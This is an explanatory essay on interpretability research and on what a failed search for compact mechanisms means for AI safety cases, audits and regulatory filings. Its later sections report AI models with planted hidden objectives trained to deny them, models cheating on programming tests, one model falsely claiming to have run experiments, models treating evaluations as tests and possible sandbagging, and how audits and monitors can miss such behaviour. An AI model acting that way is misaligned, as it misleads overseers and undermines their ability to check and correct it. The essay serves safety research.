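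The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance with the rest of the model held at its average values. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating the sparse circuits severely damaged the full model's performance on the tasks.

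One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one for whether a quotation mark is present and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

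Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second closing bracket. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability failed in this way.

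Gao and colleagues found no comparably small circuit in a dense model, yet a bracket-counting mechanism from a sparse model correctly predicted how dense models would fail on long lists. Dense models may therefore use the same averaging method but spread it over many more connections. If so, their mechanism is compact as an algorithm but not in the number of weights it uses. One shared error is limited evidence for this, because other methods of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

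The small circuits make it reasonable to raise the prior probability that a dense model also has a compact mechanism, but they don't refute an absence claim about the dense model, which has different weights. The same pruning method returned circuits 16 times larger in the dense model. This is only slight evidence against a compact mechanism there, because the method may work less well on dense models.

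Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and dense models with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between their internal states before each attention and MLP layer. They run mixtures that switch from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model to keep the output close to the dense model's. If this works well, the sparse model explains the dense one, and a small circuit in it could refute an absence claim. The translation would have to count towards the size of the explanation, since it could perform much of the computation itself. The results are preliminary.

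The method also makes models much less capable. At a fixed total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Condensing a trained model

*Circuit Condensation*, from August 2026, starts with a trained model and changes it slightly. Senthil Kumar ranks the connections by importance for a behaviour, cuts the weakest 30 per cent, and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. The original weights stay fixed. The program accepts the cut only if accuracy on the task and general ability to predict text stay within 5 per cent. Otherwise it undoes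 the cut and tries a smaller one.

The experiments covered four behaviours, including the Mary-and-John task, in eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one from the best search that left the weights unchanged. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. The reduction was largest on the Mary-and-John task and on induction, at about 18 times each, and smallest on completing Python documentation, at 2.7 times.

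Senthil Kumar also ran the same pruning procedure without the adapter. The resulting circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the changes to the weights rather than from a better search of the original model.

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough to test every subset. In 11 of these, no smaller subset worked. Most of the others had only one to three unnecessary connections, but one had 12 connections when three were enough. The comparable circuits in the original models had at least 68 connections, too many to test this way. The tests did not cover connections that pruning had already removed.

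There is good evidence that condensation keeps much of the original computation:

- A circuit found in the original model by the usual ranking typically contained all the connections in the condensed circuit. It contained 8 per cent of a random set of the same size.
- The condensed circuit typically gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5 per cent of new prompts.
- In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, it predicted the original model's errors better than an equally small circuit from the original model. The typical score was 0.894 against 0.645, where 0.5 is guessing.
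- On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, 17 of its 24 heads have roles in the circuit that Wang and colleagues published.

This still does not refute the claim that the original model has no compact mechanism. To refute it, the few remaining connections would have to produce the behaviour with the original weights, and the search that kept those weights usually needed many more connections. The adapter learns to match the original model's outputs, not its internal steps, so it can reroute part of the computation. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the condensed circuit is close to behaviourally faithful, but its explanatory faithfulness is less certain.

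One experiment suggests the adapted circuit is tidier than the original model. Senthil Kumar swapped the information that the S-inhibition heads carry between prompts, which should reverse the model's answer. It did so in 93 per cent of cases in the adapted circuit but in only 64.5 per cent in the original model. The original model may carry out the same steps with backup routes that the swap does not disrupt, or it may partly use another method. Any such routes would have to be part of a complete explanation of the original.

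The small connection count also excludes the adapter. Naming 13 of the 43,993 connections in the largest graph takes about 168 bits, while an adapter that makes a rank-8 change to a single 768-by-768 weight matrix contains 12,288 numbers. An explanation of the original model may no longer be short if it includes both the condensed circuit and the changes that made it possible.

Condensation is more useful as a source of hypotheses. It shows that a model very close to the original can perform a behaviour with few connections, and those connections also rank highly in the original. A researcher whose first search failed could work out the mechanism in the condensed model, then test its predictions on the original. If the mechanism also predicted the effects of swapping internal states in the original, that would be evidence against the claim that the original has no compact mechanism.

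### What the reopened verdicts had in common

| Earlier verdict | What changed | Does the new work refute the verdict for the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's neurons combine unrelated things | A better architecture, and a second look at the old one | Partly, if the new readings hold up |
| Few language-model neurons are readable | Newer models, stronger tools and other standards | Not shown for the models from 2023 |
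| Arithmetic relies on thousands of separate heuristics | A description of what groups of neurons share | Largely, for addition |
| Simple tasks need large circuits | New or adapted weights | No |

In the first three cases, the verdict was broader than the evidence. Researchers had published only one circuit of the car-and-dog kind. A study of a single 512-neuron layer helped shape expectations about much larger networks. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons only one by one. In each case, a claim limited to the model, units and methods the researchers used would have been much harder to overturn.

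Some limits of the tools also looked like properties of the model. Descriptions based only on a neuron's inputs missed the neuron that adds "John", and an audit limited to earlier text misread the Titanic neuron. Applying either method to more neurons would have repeated the mistake. Researchers found these errors by examining what the neurons add to the output or help predict.

These cases don't show how often negative verdicts are wrong, because researchers are more likely to reopen a verdict they already doubt, and a second failure attracts less attention than a reversal. The new verdict on neurons needs the same scrutiny as the old one. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate by labelling neurons independently.

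## What absence findings mean for safety cases

A developer that has searched a model and found nothing may want to use that result when deciding whether to release the model. It can justify that decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this coding assistant will not insert security flaws into our software". It then explains why the evidence, which might be test results or findings about the model's internals, supports that claim.

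"We found no compact explanation of this behaviour" affects a safety case differently from "we found no harmful mechanism", although the two sound alike. The first means that the behaviour remains opaque, so the developer lacks evidence that it might have used. Developers offer the second as evidence of safety, but this evidence is only as strong as the search's ability to detect harmful mechanisms.

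### One coding assistant, two arguments

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to write code without supervision. It hopes to argue from an understanding of how the assistant works:

1. In 10,000 test tasks, the assistant inserted no security flaws.
2. A compact mechanism explains how the assistant writes security checks, and correctly predicts what it does on new tasks.
3. The assistant will therefore write safe code on tasks that nobody has tested.

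The company searches and finds no compact mechanism, so it can no longer use step 2, and step 3 depends on the tests alone. By the rule of three, 10,000 tasks without a flaw are compatible with a flaw rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Over a million real tasks, that could mean about 300 flaws, or more if the real tasks differ from the tests.

If the search missed a compact mechanism, the company was wrong to give up step 2. The rest of its argument still holds, because it doesn't rely on one. But its case is weaker than it could have been, and the company may restrict a safe product. The error is more serious if the missed mechanism would have revealed a danger.

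Now suppose the company argues from a search for something harmful:

1. If the assistant were going to insert flaws, a mechanism inside it would produce them.
2. The company searched for such a mechanism and found none.
3. The assistant has no such mechanism. (This step fails if the search missed one.)
4. The assistant will therefore not insert flaws, even on tasks that nobody has tested.

If step 3 is false, nothing supports step 4, and the company releases a dangerous assistant with more confidence than it would have had from the tests alone.

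A model with no compact mechanism for deception could still be deceptive, so it would also be a mistake to treat opacity as a kind of safety. Harmful behaviour could come from thousands of small contributions, which searches for compact mechanisms are least likely to detect. Evidence that a behaviour is opaque therefore makes it harder to rule out a harmful mechanism behind it.

### Audits with planted objectives

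The most direct evidence on sensitivity comes from audits in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group looks for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. With so few teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other objectives.

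Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods.

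The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 audits.

The table shows some of the success rates. The last column gives the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour after an audit finds nothing. The calculation uses each success rate as the audit's sensitivity, with a prior probability of 10 per cent and no false positives.

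| Models and tools | Success rate | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest models, average over tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |

An audit would need a sensitivity of about 91 per cent to lower the probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and about 99 per cent to lower it to 0.1 per cent. To support the 99 per cent figure, the audit would have to find around 300 planted behaviours without missing any.

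The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. This tool did not look inside the audited model. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

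These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find another planted behaviour, which was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

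A search can also fail after finding the right evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results, not just the tool.

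### What these audits leave untested

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find it. The tests therefore gave no false-positive rate, which matters in a real audit, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

The success rates may overstate success on real problems. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas problems that arise in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The rates may also be too low, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the researchers expect more capable agents to use the tools better. The benchmark's main results cover only one base model, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

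An audit can also succeed without finding a mechanism. The agent only had to name the behaviour, and it often did so from ordinary conversation. Its success rate measures how well auditors detect bad behaviour, which is useful for a safety case, but not how often a circuit search finds the mechanism behind it. Finally, a model may be shaped, deliberately or by its training, so that an inspection misses something it would find in a planted test case.

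### An early sketch of the argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published hypothetical safety cases in 2024 for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), one of the three is based on interpretability. It is an argument that a model has no active harmful mechanism, and it has four main parts:

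- Researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features linked to deception, harmful intent and malign planning.
- They change the features that represent being tested or being in real use, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.
- A red team builds misaligned models, and a blue team checks whether the method detects them.
- The developer monitors the worrying features in real use. If they are active more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

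A strength of the sketch is its positive control, the contest between red and blue teams. But according to *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, the planted problems may not resemble the ways real misalignment would arise.

The argument also requires any harmful plan to activate a feature that the researchers have already identified. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how they would identify one. Automated labelling needs examples of text that activate a feature, but by the sketch's rule, such features are almost never active in ordinary use. Deliberately misaligned models could supply examples, but then the list of identified features would cover only the kinds of misalignment that somebody had thought to build. Grosse acknowledges that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage by the model.

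### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers need something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. His main reason is that a deceptive model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He bets strongly that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

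A week or so of debate followed, and Nanda (2025) set out the opposing view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also have errors. Unless there are major breakthroughs, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. He still wants both, because one may catch a problem that the other misses.

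One of Nanda's arguments in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* concerns absence. In a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion, Nanda asks how anyone could know they hadn't just missed a deception circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent. One commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. A further objection was that many pieces which each make sense could still combine into something unexpected.

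Another commenter thought a safety case might not need to rule out every harmful mechanism if developers could tell whether deception was rising or falling from one model to the next. A method that misses half of all cases could still detect such a trend, but only if it misses about the same share in each model. That share could rise if more capable models are harder to interpret.

Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A safety case that relied on a search alone for that figure would need about 3,000 positive controls without a miss, by the rule of three. *AuditBench* has 56 models, and the auditor failed on many of them. Those results are closer to Nanda's view than to Amodei's goal for 2027. However, they come from one small auditing model and public tools, and developers may have better methods. Nanda also says he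 can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on the model's internals. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations at a given token into an English description. An AI investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written.

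In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs", although the model had no tools for running code. The descriptions of its activations included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew from the session that the result was made up.

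The investigator found several other patterns, such as a model treating a conversation as a test without saying so. Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. That conclusion applies to what the investigator found, and it would take a good deal more evidence to show what the model lacks. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it had little chance of finding a mechanism that leaves behaviour looking normal. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training could have changed them. The section doesn't report how often the method finds known problems.

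A separate check looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A grading model read 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The sample was large enough to detect any sandbagging common enough to distort the results. It is less certain that the grader would recognise sandbagging from the text alone.

In the card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of the model's behaviour in a set of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything found inside the model.

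Internal inspection has a similarly modest role in earlier documents. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven topics under the claim that the model can't undermine its alignment assessment. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" interpretability methods. The June card for Mythos 5 contains a positive finding. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it knows these actions are transgressive.

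Inspection has been more useful for casting doubt on other evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural tests. In 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is.

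### What a justified absence finding should change

A developer with good evidence that a behaviour has no compact mechanism should stop counting on an explanation of that behaviour and support its safety claim in ways that don't require understanding the model's internals.

Behavioural tests are the obvious replacement, but they have to cover more than before. In the coding example, the mechanism was supposed to cover untested tasks, so the company now needs to test a much wider range of tasks. It also needs evidence that the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Researchers can sometimes get this evidence by changing the model's activations directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on a Claude Sonnet model in which simple steering of this kind did better than more complex methods.

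Probes can also help, and they need only labelled examples of a behaviour, not an account of its mechanism. Smith and colleagues' linear probe detected new kinds of jailbreak almost perfectly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes, which he calls simple, boring and effective. Probes are useful in a safety case mainly because developers can measure how often a probe misses labelled cases, though it can still fail on forms of the behaviour that nobody has labelled.

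A developer could instead retrain the model so that its circuits are smaller. The safety case would then have to cover the retrained model, which needs its own tests. Current methods for training readable models from scratch also make them much less capable.

If none of this is enough, the developer can limit the assistant's use, for example to 10,000 tasks instead of a million. At the highest flaw rate the tests haven't ruled out, that would mean about three flaws instead of 300. There would also be little enough code for people to review the riskiest parts by hand.

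Another of the *Three Sketches* goes further and assumes that the model may be actively deceptive. The developer restricts where the model works, has a weaker but trusted model check its outputs, and tests whether a red team could get an attack past the checks. One commenter on *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* points out that the test situations must be at least as easy to attack as the real ones, but don't have to look real. This argument needs no finding about the model's internals, so neither kind of absence finding undermines it. In exchange, the developer gives up some of the benefits of using the model widely.

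### The incentive to stop early

A developer that wants to report "no harmful mechanism found" has an incentive to use a less sensitive search, which is cheaper and more likely to give that result. Even an honest team under pressure to release a model may investigate every alarming result until it finds an innocent explanation, but accept reassuring results immediately.

A developer that stops searching early and concludes that its model is opaque loses a possible argument for safety, but it also saves money and gains an excuse for not explaining the model. A developer that wants to present a circuit as evidence has a reason to keep trying different settings until one gives a convincing circuit, and to report only that one.

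Some commenters on the 2024 sketches expected problems of this sort. One predicted that companies would not write safety cases this detailed until they were basically already training artificial general intelligence, and would then rush them and not publish them. Another thought companies might write them grudgingly, without taking them seriously, because a government body demanded it.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took Anthropic six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. Anthropic said that a separate internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both agreed with its estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. METR (2025) also assessed whether it had received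 enough information, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

A review like this can catch a weak argument, but it comes after the developer has chosen how to search and when to stop. Someone who doesn't benefit from a clean result should set the stopping rule for a no-harm finding before the search begins. An outside reviewer could plant problems in some copies of the model, leave other copies alone, and give them all to the developer's auditors without saying which is which. The results would give both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate of the search. The reviewer could then require a minimum sensitivity instead of a fixed amount of effort, since a long search can miss as much as a short one. The reviewer would need access to the model's weights, which developers may be reluctant to grant.

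Governments could also set the rule, but Amodei thinks it is too early to require internal inspections by law, because it isn't clear what the law should ask for. He would rather governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. If companies also had to disclose the sensitivity of their searches, readers could judge a clean result for themselves.

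### Filing evidence under the EU AI Act

The question also affects the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Under the text as amended in 2026, which Mahale quotes, this documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

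None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider whose search found no compact mechanism could still describe the system's design, its inputs and how staff use its outputs. It could also report the failed search, which would be more informative than leaving it out. Regulators and courts would decide whether that satisfies the law. But if a provider files a circuit as an explanation, a second analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible one.

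Mahale proposes a test for this, which works as follows:

1. The provider lists every reasonable choice of settings for the analysis, with a published source for each.
2. It publishes a fixed program that turns any circuit into a statement for the file.
3. It runs the analysis with every combination of settings and counts how often each statement results.
4. The evidence is stable enough to file if the most common statement's share is at least 1 − α, where α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate.

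With α at 20 per cent, for example, four-fifths of the analyses must agree. In Mahale's study of the Mary-and-John task, only 41 per cent of the analyses produced the most common statement. A much vaguer statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and the more common one still reached only 73 per cent. Fixing any single setting for everyone did not solve the problem.

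The test spares regulators from having to decide which settings are right. But a provider chooses the list of settings, so it could leave out those that give awkward results. Circuits can also agree on a statement that is inaccurate. In Mahale's study, every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, because such circuits touch so much of the model. Random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement. A provider that allowed only very large circuits could therefore pass the test with a statement that reveals nothing about the model. Requiring the filed circuits to agree more often than random ones of the same size would prevent this.

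The test would be even less suitable for a claim of absence. Mahale excluded more than half of the analyses because they found no acceptable circuit. If "no circuit found" had counted as a statement, it would have been the most common one, and among analyses that scored circuits by sufficiency it would have nearly passed the test with α at 20 per cent. A regulator that accepted agreement among failed searches as proof of absence could approve the least sensitive searches, so a filing that claims absence would also need to report a measured sensitivity.
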